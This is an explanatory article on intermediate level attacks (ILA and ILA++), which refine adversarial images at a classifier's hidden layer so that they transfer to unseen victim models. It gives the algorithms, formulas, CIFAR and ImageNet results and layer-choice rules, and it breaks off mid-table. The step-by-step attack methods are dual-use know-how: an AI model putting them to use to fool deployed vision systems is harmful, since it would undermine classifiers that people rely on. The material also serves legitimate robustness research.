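# Intermediate level attacks: strengthening adversarial images by enlarging their effect on a hidden layer

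## What is a transfer attack, and what does refining at a hidden layer add?

An intermediate level attack makes small, hardly noticeable changes to an image so that image classifiers mislabel it, including classifiers whose inner workings the attacker cannot inspect. First, an ordinary attack produces an altered image that fools one classifier the attacker has access to. The attacker then measures how the alteration changed one of that classifier's hidden layers, and searches for a new image, within the same limit on pixel changes, that pushes the layer further in the same direction. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method and named it ILA. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) developed it into the form that later work builds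 on.

### Adversarial images and the pixel budget

A neural image classifier passes pixel values through a chain of layers to produce one score per class. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the layers' weights in small steps that tend to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels in steps that raise the loss. If the classifier gets the resulting image wrong, it is an adversarial image.

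*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that tiny changes can fool deep networks because the networks behave largely linearly. Earlier explanations had attributed this to extreme nonlinearity. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the sum moves by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values (three per pixel). With m = 0.01 and a shift of 8/255 in each value, each value moves the sum by about 0.0003 on average, and together they move it by about 47.

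The budget, ε, limits the size of the shift. In most of this literature, ε caps the change to each pixel value separately, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness levels in either direction. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept ε to 16 levels or fewer in most experiments, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

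### White-box access, black-box access and transfer

An attacker with white-box access knows the classifier's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the classifier's predictions. One way to attack a black box is to send it many images and estimate its gradient from its predictions, but Li, Guo and Chen (2020) point out in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* that queries can be costly or hard to issue, and that a defender can sometimes detect their pattern.

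In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial image on a source model they can inspect, then presents it to a victim model they can't inspect. They don't need to query the victim while building the image. Kurakin and colleagues printed a photograph of a washing machine, along with adversarially altered versions, and pointed a phone's camera app at the prints. The app recognised the clean print but misclassified the altered ones, although the attack hadn't used the app's model.

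The linear account offers a reason why an image made for one network can fool another. On this account, a large enough change raises a classifier's loss whenever it has a positive dot product with that classifier's gradient. The attacker therefore needs only a roughly right direction, and networks that learned the same task tend to have similar gradient directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial images on a deep network and showing them to two simpler models. Among the images that both the deep network and the simpler model got wrong, a linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, whose response is far less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. They claimed only that linearity explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

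### The baseline attacks

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Write x for the clean image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. FGSM takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The iterative version, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues called the basic iterative method, takes many steps of a smaller size α and computes a new gradient before each:

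x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here "clip" returns any value that has left the budget, or the valid range of brightness, to the nearest permitted value.

For example, suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, and the attacker has a budget of 8 and uses a step of 5 to keep the example short. If the gradient at this value is +0.02 on the clean image, the first step raises the value to 105, because only the gradient's sign counts. The attacker then recomputes the gradient on the altered image. If it is still positive, the second step gives 110, which clipping reduces to 108, the edge of the budget. If it has turned negative because the other pixels have also changed, the second step returns the value to 100. FGSM would have moved the value straight to 108, with no chance of correction. In practice the steps are smaller. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set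 the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten for a budget of 8.

I-FGSM is the usual baseline attack in work on intermediate level attacks, but several others recur:

- MI-FGSM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), accumulates the gradients of past steps, each scaled to the same length, and follows the sign of the total.
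- DI²-FGSM, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), randomly resizes and pads the image, with a set probability, before computing each gradient.
- PGD, from Madry and colleagues, takes the same clipped steps as I-FGSM, usually from a random starting point inside the budget.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change that causes an error by trading distance against loss, so nothing guarantees that its result respects a fixed budget.
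- DeepFool steps towards the nearest decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted class changes, and so also aims at a small change.
- LinBP, from Guo, Li and Chen, leaves the forward calculation alone but computes the gradient as though some of the later nonlinearities were absent.

### Success on the source, failure elsewhere

Repeated steps make an attack far stronger on the source model but can make it weaker on other models. Xie and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, choosing only ones that all their test networks classified correctly. They altered these photographs with Inception-v3 as the source model and a budget of 15 levels. The table gives the success rates, meaning the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

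| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| DI²-FGSM | 99.9% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| MI-FGSM and DI²-FGSM combined | 99.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% |

I-FGSM almost always fools its source network, but its images transfer less well than those made by FGSM, which takes a single step. Dong and colleagues found the same ordering for the same four networks, but with different success rates. Their I-FGSM images fooled Inception-v4 22.8% of the time, compared with 14.8% here, so it is safest to compare success rates within one paper's table.

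Poor transfer is usually explained as overfitting. A model overfits when its weights suit the training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Similarly, an attack overfits when its pixel changes suit the source network so closely that they work badly on other networks. According to Dong and colleagues, FGSM underfits because it assumes that the loss is linear across the whole budget, which is false for large changes. I-FGSM updates its direction at every step, but it greedily follows the source's gradient into poor local maxima of the loss, which are specific to that network and unlikely to exist in another. Momentum makes the update direction more stable. Random resizing works like data augmentation in training, since the altered image must raise the loss under many slightly different views.

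*The Scissors Effect* (2026) still describes FGSM and PGD as overfitting to the source's local curvature, but adds that random resizing harms transfer when the source model is itself robust to attack. Taking too many steps cannot be the only cause of overfitting, because Li and colleagues found that plain I-FGSM transferred better as the number of steps grew on small images from CIFAR-100.

### Room at the hidden layer

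All of these baseline attacks judge an altered image by what comes out at the end of the source model. A hidden-layer attack puts the goal earlier. Cut the source model in two at a chosen layer: φ maps the image to that layer, and c maps the layer to the prediction, so that the whole classifier is c(φ(x)). An altered image x′ then has a hidden-layer perturbation

d = φ(x′) − φ(x),

a list of numbers as long as the layer's output. In an intermediate level attack the attacker also fixes a direction v in the same space, the guide, and tries to make d as long as possible when measured along v. That length is the projection of d on v.

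Huang and colleagues justify moving to a hidden layer by describing a trade-off between a perturbation's direction and its size. The direction a baseline attack finds is probably not the best one for transfer, but it is a reasonable guide, since it transfers far better than random noise. Larger perturbations are also generally more effective, whichever layer they are measured at. Giving up a little accuracy of direction for a larger perturbation should therefore improve transfer. The direction can't be given up entirely, because a large perturbation in an arbitrary direction is just noise.

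That exchange is hardly available among the pixels. At ε = 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image can change by at most 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, so the ℓ2 length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) cannot exceed 0.031 × √150,528, or about 12.2. FGSM already reaches this maximum in its one step, except for pixels too close to black or white to move the full distance and any whose gradient is exactly zero. The attacker is left to choose which values go up and which go down.

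No such cap applies directly to d. In the earlier example, if the unit's weights all have size 0.01, a change that matches their signs moves the sum by 47. A change with random signs and the same pixel length of 12.2 typically moves it by about 0.12, some 388 times less. A hidden layer contains many units and several stages of nonlinearity, so an attacker can't get the largest possible change in every unit at once. The budget still limits d, but that limit depends on φ, and an attack that optimizes only the final loss need not come near it.

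Li and colleagues report that the length of d varies from about 0 to more than 100 during a multi-step attack on CIFAR-100. Some of that range is trivial, because I-FGSM starts from the clean image, where d is zero, and a layer's activations are on a different scale from pixel brightness. A long d also doesn't guarantee any effect on the victim model, which has its own hidden layers. The 2018 ILA paper hypothesized that networks share their earlier features and diverge later, so disrupting one network's features at the right depth produces a disruption that transfers to others.

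### Earlier attacks on hidden layers

Attacks that work on hidden layers predate ILA. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015) altered a clean image until its internal representation resembled that of a second, unrelated image. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) sets out the underlying problem, which in the present notation, with r for the second image, is to minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(r)‖² while keeping every pixel of x′ within the budget around x. The 2015 paper studied representations rather than transfer, and it showed that two images that look nothing alike to a person can be near neighbours inside the network. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) generalised the method to let the attacker target any set of feature values at any layer.

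Transfer became the goal with TAP, an attack that Zhou, Hou and colleagues introduced in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018). TAP adds to the ordinary loss a reward for distance between the clean and altered images across all the intermediate layers, without moving the altered image toward a particular target. Zhou and colleagues found that adding a term to keep the perturbation smooth also helps it transfer.

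*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) came out between the first ILA preprint and the full ILA paper, which cites it. Its activation attack returns to feature matching, but for targeted transfer, in which the victim model must choose a particular wrong class. The attacker picks an image of that class and perturbs the clean image so that its features at one layer move towards those of the picked image. Inkawhich and colleagues report a gain of over 30% on targeted measures over competition-winning methods, and found that the choice of layer matters.

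Feature matching and the activation attack thus need another image to set the direction of d, while TAP rewards distance from the clean image in any direction. ILA takes its direction from a baseline attack that has already run. The guide is the hidden-layer perturbation that attack produced, v = φ(x_baseline) − φ(x), and the refinement stage searches for an image whose d has a larger projection onto v. Any baseline attack can supply this guide, including one not designed to transfer.

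Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with the network ResNet18 as the source model. They report the share of altered images that a model still classifies correctly, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Twenty steps of I-FGSM cut the source model's accuracy to 3.3% but left another network, SENet18, at 44.4%. When ten steps of refinement replaced the last ten of I-FGSM, SENet18's accuracy fell to 27.5%, while the source model's was slightly higher than before, at 7.6%.

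## How does the original intermediate level attack work?

Between the 2018 preprint and the 2019 paper, Huang and colleagues changed where ILA's refinement stage starts, what it maximises and how it moves the pixels.

### The algorithm, line by line

To run the 2019 version, the attacker needs a clean image x and the image x_baseline that a baseline attack made from it. They choose a layer of the source model, which fixes φ, and set a budget ε, a step size s and a number of steps n. In the present notation, the algorithm runs as follows:

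1. Set x′ = x.
2. Compute the guide, v = φ(x_baseline) − φ(x).
3. Compute the current hidden-layer perturbation, d = φ(x′) − φ(x).
4. Move every pixel value by s in the direction that raises the objective. If the objective is the dot product d·v, x′ becomes x′ + s · sign(∇(d·v)), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels of x′.
5. Clip x′ to the budget around x.
6. Clip x′ to the valid range of brightness.
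7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until n steps are complete, then output x′.

The paper's listing calculates v inside the loop. Since v never changes, the official code, *Intermediate Level Attack*, computes it once before the loop.

Step 4 has the same form as a step of I-FGSM, with d·v in place of the loss. The gradient of d·v depends on how strongly each pixel value affects each unit of the hidden layer, and on how far the baseline attack moved that unit. Suppose the layer has two units and v = (2, 1), so the baseline attack raised the first unit by 2 and the second by 1. If brightening a certain pixel raises the first unit at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the second at a rate of 0.4, then d·v changes at a rate of 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is positive, so the attacker brightens the pixel, even though this lowers the second unit, which the baseline attack had raised.

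The refinement stage uses neither the correct label nor c, the part of the source model after the chosen layer, so all the information about which changes cause mistakes has to come from v.

### What the baseline attack contributes

In Step 1, the refinement stage restarts from the clean image. This is easy to overlook because Huang and colleagues call ILA a fine-tuning of an existing adversarial image, which suggests that refinement starts from the baseline's image. But their algorithm starts from the clean image, and they describe the refinement stage in their experiments as starting "from scratch" and using the baseline's image as a reference. The function in the code for *Intermediate Level Attack* also copies the clean images, although a comment there describes the baseline's images as the starting point.

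"Fine-tuning" was accurate in the 2018 preprint, where Huang and colleagues initialized x′ to x_baseline. The 2019 paper still uses the word, although the starting point had changed by then.

With the restart, x_baseline affects the final image only through v. The refined image may therefore produce a similar hidden-layer perturbation with quite different pixel changes. In principle, the baseline attack could even exceed the budget, because the refinement stage clips x′ and never adds the baseline's pixel changes to it. However, the restart discards the baseline attack's progress on the pixels, so the attacker has to build d up again from zero.

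### Two objectives

The 2019 paper offers two objectives for step 4. The projection objective, ILAP, is to maximise

d·v.

Because v is fixed, the image that maximizes d·v also maximizes the projection of d on v, which is d·v/‖v‖. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, so doubling the length of v would change nothing. ILAP therefore uses only the direction in which the baseline attack moved the layer's output, not how far it moved.

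The flexible objective, ILAF, is to maximise

α · ‖d‖/‖v‖ + (d·v)/(‖d‖·‖v‖).

The first term compares the length of d with the length of the guide. The second is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The weight α sets how much length counts relative to direction, and is unrelated to the I-FGSM step size, which is also written α. The formula is the same in both papers and in the code.

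Dividing ILAP's objective, d·v, by the constant ‖v‖² gives the length ratio multiplied by the cosine. ILAP therefore multiplies the two quantities that ILAF adds.

To see the difference this makes, suppose v is again (2, 1) and the pixel budget allows only three hidden-layer perturbations: (2, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 5).

| d | ‖d‖/‖v‖ | Cosine | ILAP: d·v | ILAF, α = 1 | ILAF, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
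| (2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| (4, 1) | 1.84 | 0.98 | 9 | 2.82 | 1.90 |
| (1, 5) | 2.28 | 0.61 | 7 | 2.89 | 1.75 |

The perturbation (2, 1) repeats the guide exactly. Under ILAP, (4, 1) scores highest because it is almost twice as long as the guide and only about 13 degrees away from it. The perturbation (1, 5) is longer still, but it scores lower than (4, 1) because it lies 52 degrees from the guide. Under ILAF, (1, 5) narrowly scores highest at α = 1, while (4, 1) scores highest at α = 0.5. The two tie at an α of about 0.83.

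Because ILAF adds its terms, a perturbation can score well on size alone. If (−3, 6) were also within reach, it would be three times as long as the guide and at right angles to it. Its dot product with v is 0, so it scores 0 under ILAP, but under ILAF with α = 1 it scores 3.00, more than any of the others. An attacker who sets α too high therefore risks a large perturbation in a direction unrelated to the baseline attack. In practice, attackers can't list the perturbations within reach and compare them. They take a few small steps to increase the score, so the result also depends on where they start.

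The starting point also matters for ILAF. In the 2018 preprint, ILAF was the only objective, and refinement began at the baseline's image. There, d = v and the cosine is already 1, so changing direction could only lower the cosine term. Huang and colleagues set α to 3 with I-FGSM as the baseline attack and to 5 with MI-FGSM, which puts most of the weight on length. In the 2019 version, d starts at zero, where the cosine is undefined, so the code in *Intermediate Level Attack* uses d itself in place of d/‖d‖ whenever d is zero.

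The code also joins the hidden-layer outputs of all the images in a batch into one long vector before computing either objective. This doesn't affect ILAP, because the dot product of the long vectors is the sum of the images' separate dot products, and each image's pixels affect only its own term. But for ILAF, the length ratio and the cosine describe the whole batch, so the balance between length and direction for one image depends partly on the other images in its batch.

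### The test on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues tested ILAP on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with four networks: ResNet18, SENet18, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet. The networks were 94.6% to 95.6% accurate on clean images. Each network served in turn as the source model, with the other three as victim models. The budget was ε = 0.015 on the 0–1 scale, or just under four of the 255 brightness levels.

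Plain I-FGSM and ILAP each computed twenty gradients per image. ILAP used ten for the guide and ten for the refinement stage. The table gives the accuracy after each attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Source model | Attack | ResNet18 | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | I-FGSM | 3.3% (source) | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |
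| ResNet18 | ILAP, layer 4 | 7.6% (source) | 27.5% | 27.7% | 35.8% |
| SENet18 | I-FGSM | 36.8% | 2.4% (source) | 38.0% | 48.4% |
| SENet18 | ILAP, layer 4 | 25.8% | 7.9% (source) | 25.9% | 33.7% |
| DenseNet121 | I-FGSM | 45.1% | 43.4% | 2.6% (source) | 47.3% |
| DenseNet121 | ILAP, layer 6 | 26.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% (source) | 28.6% |
| GoogLeNet | I-FGSM | 55.9% | 55.6% | 48.9% | 0.9% (source) |
| GoogLeNet | ILAP, layer 9 | 34.0% | 33.1% | 28.7% | 0.8% (source) |

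Transfer improved by 11 to 23 percentage points in all twelve pairs of source and victim. With 10,000 images, the sampling error on each figure is about half a point, so chance can't explain gains this large.

When the source model was ResNet18 or SENet18, the refined images fooled it less often than I-FGSM's images did. They did slightly better than I-FGSM's on the other two source models. The result depends largely on the layer. Refining at layer 5 of ResNet18 instead of layer 4 lowered the source model's accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 3.3% for I-FGSM. An attacker can thus use the same method to attack the source model more effectively, but has to choose a later layer than the one that transfers best.

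The two attacks also used different step sizes, which might seem to favour ILAP. The configuration in *Intermediate Level Attack* scales pixels from −1 to 1, so the budget becomes 0.03. I-FGSM uses a step of 0.002, and ILAP's refinement uses 0.006. A pixel value therefore takes fifteen steps in the same direction to reach the edge of the budget under I-FGSM, but only five under ILAP.

A check in the paper's appendix suggests that this is unlikely to explain the gain. Using 1,600 images and ResNet18 as the source model, Huang and colleagues raised the I-FGSM step to 0.008, which is larger than the refinement step. Accuracy after attack went from 44.9% to 45.6% on SENet18, from 47.1% to 46.8% on DenseNet121 and from 59.3% to 60.0% on GoogLeNet. Even larger steps made transfer slightly worse on all three networks.

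The effect of restarting from the clean image is harder to measure. In the 2018 preprint, Huang and colleagues started from the baseline's image, maximised ILAF, and moved each pixel in proportion to the gradient, with a step size of 1.0, whereas the 2019 version uses only the gradient's sign. With ResNet18 as the source model, the preprint's version reduced accuracy to 27.4%, 27.4% and 36.1% on SENet18, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet, almost the same as in the table above. With SENet18 as the source model, the 2019 version was stronger by 2.3 to 2.6 points. The two versions differ in three ways, so these figures can't isolate the effect of any one change, but they do show that the preprint's version achieved most of the gain over I-FGSM without the restart.

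The code includes a demonstration on a photograph of a polar bear, this time with networks trained on ImageNet and a budget of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale. I-FGSM on ResNet18 produced an image that ResNet18 labelled as a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog. DenseNet121 and AlexNet still labelled it as a polar bear. After refinement at layer 4, both labelled the image as a kuvasz, another white dog. A third victim, SqueezeNet, had already misclassified the I-FGSM image.

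### The small gain from ILAF

Huang and colleagues also compared the best ILAF result with the best ILAP result on CIFAR-10, again with ResNet18 as the source model and I-FGSM as the baseline attack.

| Victim model | ILAP, best | ILAF, best |
|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 27.5% | 26.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.8% | 34.7% |

ILAF gains 1.1 or 1.2 points over ILAP, which itself gains 17 to 23 points over I-FGSM. The best α differed for each model, and according to the paper, ILAF needs substantial tuning to beat ILAP. The paper recommends ILAP as the version that works without such tuning.

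The case for ILAF is weaker than it looks in the table, because the comparison uses the best value of α for each victim model. Finding that value would require testing several on the victim, and in a transfer attack the attacker is assumed to be unable to do this. An attacker who had to fix α in advance could easily do worse with ILAF than with ILAP.

### Choosing the layer without seeing the victim

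ILAP still requires choosing a layer, which matters much more than the choice of α. The 2018 preprint reports accuracy after attack for every layer of ResNet18, with ResNet18 as the source model and ILAF as the objective. ResNet18 starts with a convolution, followed by a normalisation layer that rescales the result, four groups of blocks, and a linear layer that produces the class scores.

| Layer | Part of ResNet18 | ResNet18 (source) | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
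|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First convolution | 12.3% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| 1 | Normalisation | 12.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| 2 | First group | 15.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| 3 | Second group | 12.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| 4 | Third group | 7.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| 5 | Fourth group | 5.5% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| 6 | Linear layer | 6.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| – | I-FGSM, 20 steps | 3.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

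With ResNet18 as the source model, refinement at any layer transfers better than I-FGSM, though at layers 5 and 6 the gain is only a point or two. With the other source models, refinement at a badly chosen layer can make the attack weaker than I-FGSM alone. Huang and colleagues found that with SENet18 as the source model, refinement at layer 2 left ResNet18 with 49.6% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for I-FGSM alone. With DenseNet121 as the source model, refinement at layer 1 left ResNet18 with 54.7% accuracy, compared with 45.1%.

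The obvious way to choose would be to try every layer and see which one fools the victim model most often, but that again requires access to the victim. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the source model:

1. Run the refinement stage once for each candidate layer, each time starting from the same clean images and the same baseline images.
2. For each set of refined images, measure ‖d‖/‖v‖ at every layer of the source model, including the layers that the run did not target. The authors call this ratio the disturbance value.
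3. Plot the average disturbance value against the layer, with one curve for each run. A curve usually has its peak at the layer that the run targeted.
4. Choose the latest layer whose curve still has such a peak.

The preprint suggests that a peak marks a layer whose output the attacker can change a lot. It argues that the latest such layer is best because the perturbation is fairly unstructured, much like random noise, and each later layer dampens it. The 2019 paper replaced this intuition with an explanation based on how close to linear the rest of the network is.

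The height of a peak may partly reflect larger pixel changes rather than better use of the layer. The guide comes from ten I-FGSM steps of 0.002, which can use at most two thirds of the pixel budget, while the refinement stage can use all of it. If a layer responded in proportion to pixel changes, that difference alone could produce a disturbance value of 1.5. For comparison, the plotted values on ResNet18 run from about 1 to 2.2. This is less of a problem for choosing a layer than for explaining why the attack works, because the rule depends on where the peaks are, not how high they are.

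For ResNet18 the last peak is at layer 4, which is also the layer that transfers best to all three victims. In the 2019 results, the last peak is also at the best layer for SENet18 (layer 4) and DenseNet121 (layer 6). For GoogLeNet the last peak is at layer 9, but layer 3 did slightly better. ILAP left accuracies of 34.0% on ResNet18, 33.1% on SENet18 and 28.7% on DenseNet121 at layer 9, compared with 32.7%, 31.8% and 28.1% at layer 3.

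The code suggests that layers 3 and 9 are neighbours, despite their numbers. Layer 3 is a pooling layer, which shrinks the feature map by keeping the largest value in each small patch. In *Intermediate Level Attack*, GoogLeNet uses this layer twice, once early on and again between layers 8 and 9. The function that records the layer's output overwrites the first result with the second. If the published results come from this code, "layer 3" is the step just before layer 9, and the rule was off by one position.

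The preprint's figures fit this reading. With GoogLeNet as the source model and ResNet18 as the victim, Huang and colleagues report accuracies after attack of 58.3% for layer 2, 34.3% for layer 3 and 44.4% for layer 4. An early layer is unlikely to differ so much from both its neighbours, but layer 3's accuracy is very close to the 34.5% for layer 8.

But the evidence for the rule is limited, because it was checked on the same four networks where the pattern was first noticed. The rule also includes no numerical test for what counts as a peak, so the attacker has to judge it from the graph.

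In practice, the rule helps avoid layers that are too late. For every source model in the preprint's results, transfer gets much worse immediately after the layer the rule selects. The table shows the accuracy left on one victim model for each source model.

| Source model | Victim model | At the selected layer | One layer later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SENet18 | 27.4% (layer 4) | 42.4% |
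| SENet18 | ResNet18 | 28.1% (layer 4) | 37.3% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | 29.1% (layer 7) | 41.2% |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet18 | 35.2% (layer 9) | 58.2% |

For DenseNet121, the preprint's curves pointed to layer 7, but layer 6 worked better and left ResNet18 at 27.7%. Layer 7 was 1.4 points worse than layer 6, and layer 8 was 13.5 points worse. An attacker who can't decide between two neighbouring peaks should therefore probably choose the earlier one.

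## Can the steps of the baseline attack supply a better direction?

ILA takes its guide direction from only the last image that the baseline attack produces. Huang and colleagues describe the aim as a larger projection onto the "Best Transfer Direction", and the last image gives only an estimate of that direction. A ten-step attack also produces nine earlier images, each with its own hidden-layer perturbation and loss, but ILA does not use them.

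In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li and colleagues use all the steps of the baseline attack to fit a linear formula that predicts the loss from the hidden-layer perturbation, then take the formula's weights as the guide. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this method ILA++ and extends it to other kinds of regression.

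### Fitting a formula for the loss

Suppose the baseline attack takes p steps. After step t, the attacker records the hidden-layer perturbation dₜ = φ(xₜ) − φ(x) and the source model's loss lₜ. The baseline attack computes nearly all of these numbers anyway, so recording them costs almost nothing. The attacker then looks for weights w, one for each unit of the hidden layer, such that

w·dₜ ≈ lₜ

at every step. A unit gets a large positive weight if the loss tended to be high when the attack had raised that unit. The formula has no constant term, so it predicts a loss of zero for the clean image, which is roughly right if the source model classifies that image confidently.

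Ordinary least squares can't settle the weights. In the ImageNet tests the hidden layer is the first block of ResNet-50's third stage, which has 200,704 outputs. That means 200,704 weights and, with p = 10, only ten steps to fit them to. Endlessly many choices of w would fit the losses perfectly. Ridge regression picks one of them, or something close to one, by adding a penalty on large weights. It minimises

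Σₜ (w·dₜ − lₜ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the perturbations d₁ to dₚ, and let r be the list of losses. Setting the gradient with respect to w to zero gives (HᵀH + λI)w = Hᵀr, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀr.

The matrix in brackets has 200,704 rows and as many columns. It would take up about 160 gigabytes in ordinary 32-bit numbers, before anyone tried to invert it. There is a way round this, because

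(HᵀH + λI)Hᵀ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI).

Both sides equal HᵀHHᵀ + λHᵀ. Multiplying on the left by the inverse of the first bracket and on the right by the inverse of the second gives Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀ, so

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹r.

HHᵀ has one row and one column per step, so the attacker now inverts a ten-by-ten matrix. (Both papers also count the clean image as step 0. Its perturbation is zero, so it has no effect on w.)

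The papers get to the small matrix through the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverses of this kind, but they print it without the inverse on the left-hand side. The correct version is

(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)I − (1/λ)Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹H,

and multiplying it by Hᵀr leads to the same w as above. The slip doesn't affect the rest of their derivation.

The refinement stage is then the same as in ILAP, with w as the guide.

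### What happens when λ is very large

As λ grows, λI swamps HHᵀ, and w approaches (1/λ)Hᵀr. The weights shrink towards zero, but the length of the guide doesn't matter to the refinement stage, so the attacker can drop the factor 1/λ. That leaves the direction

Hᵀr = l₁d₁ + l₂d₂ + … + lₚdₚ,

which is the sum of the recorded perturbations, each weighted by its loss. It needs no matrix inverse at all.

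If the baseline attack takes a single step, H has one row, and w = l₁d₁ / (‖d₁‖² + λ). This is a positive multiple of d₁ for any λ, so the guide has the same direction as ILA's. The same is true if the attacker runs many steps but keeps only the last. ILA is therefore a special case of ILA++, and Li and colleagues report identical results for the two methods at p = 1.

For an example with more steps, take a hidden layer with two units and a baseline attack of three steps. The recorded perturbations are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and the losses are 1, 3 and 4. Then

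Hᵀr = 1·(1, 0) + 3·(2, 1) + 4·(2, 3) = (15, 15).

ILA would use the last perturbation, (2, 3). The table shows how the direction of the ridge guide depends on λ.

| Guide | Direction | Weight on unit 2 for each 1 on unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ILA, last step only | (2, 3) | 1.50 |
| Regression, λ = 0 | (2, 1) | 0.50 |
| Regression, λ = 1 | (3, 2) | 0.67 |
| Regression, λ = 10 | (12, 11) | 0.92 |
| Regression, λ very large | (1, 1) | 1.00 |

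At λ = 0, the regression gives the first unit twice the weight of the second. The last step of the attack raised only the second unit, by 2, and increased the loss by just 1. The earlier steps increased the loss more while moving the units less, and most of that movement was in the first unit. ILA doesn't use this history. It puts the most weight on the second unit because the attack had moved that unit furthest by the end.

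The choice of guide can change which image scores higher in the refinement stage. If the budget allowed images with d = (5, 1) and d = (1, 4), they would score 13 and 14 with ILA's guide, but 6 and 5 with the guide (1, 1).

### The effect of λ and of normalisation on CIFAR-100

Li and colleagues tested different values of λ with VGG-19 as the source model, four other networks as victims, 3,000 images from CIFAR-100 and a budget of 0.03. Small values make the most use of the losses, but they gave poor success rates on both the victims and the source model, contrary to what the example might suggest. The best average success rate on the victims was 79.55%, at λ = 10, while letting λ go to infinity gave 79.38%. They used the infinite setting for the rest of the paper because it takes less computation and removes the need to tune λ.

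Small λ probably fails because the steps of a baseline attack resemble one another. Suppose two steps have perturbations (10, 0) and (10, 1), with losses 5.0 and 5.2. An exact fit gives w = (0.5, 0.2). If the second loss were 4.9, the exact fit would be (0.5, −0.1), and the refinement stage would push the second unit the other way. The loss-weighted sum would barely change, from (102, 5.2) to (99, 4.9). A small λ therefore lets the guide depend on slight differences between nearly identical steps, and those differences are probably peculiar to the source model.

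The stretch from λ = 10 upwards is flat because Li and colleagues scaled each recorded perturbation to length 1 in this experiment. With ten such rows in H, HHᵀ can stretch a vector by a factor of ten at most, and λ = 10 already matches that maximum.

Li and colleagues call this division intermediate-level normalisation. The perturbations grow much longer during a baseline attack, so without normalisation the later ones count for more. In the two-unit example, normalising the rows changes Hᵀr from (15, 15) to about (5.9, 4.7), which is closer to the direction of the early steps. The measured benefit is tiny. With a wide ResNet as the source model and VGG-19 as the victim, the success rate was 85.53% with normalisation and 85.27% without, a difference of about eight images in 3,000. Li and colleagues kept normalisation for their later experiments, but this result gives little reason to prefer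 either version.

### How much the regression adds

The main comparison in the ECCV paper is between ILA++ and ILA. Both get their guide from ten steps of I-FGSM and then run 100 steps of refinement. Success rates are averaged over four victim models on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet. The ImageNet tests use ResNet-50 as the source model and a test set of 5,000 images.

| Dataset | ε | I-FGSM | ILA | ILA++ |
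|---|---|---|---|---|
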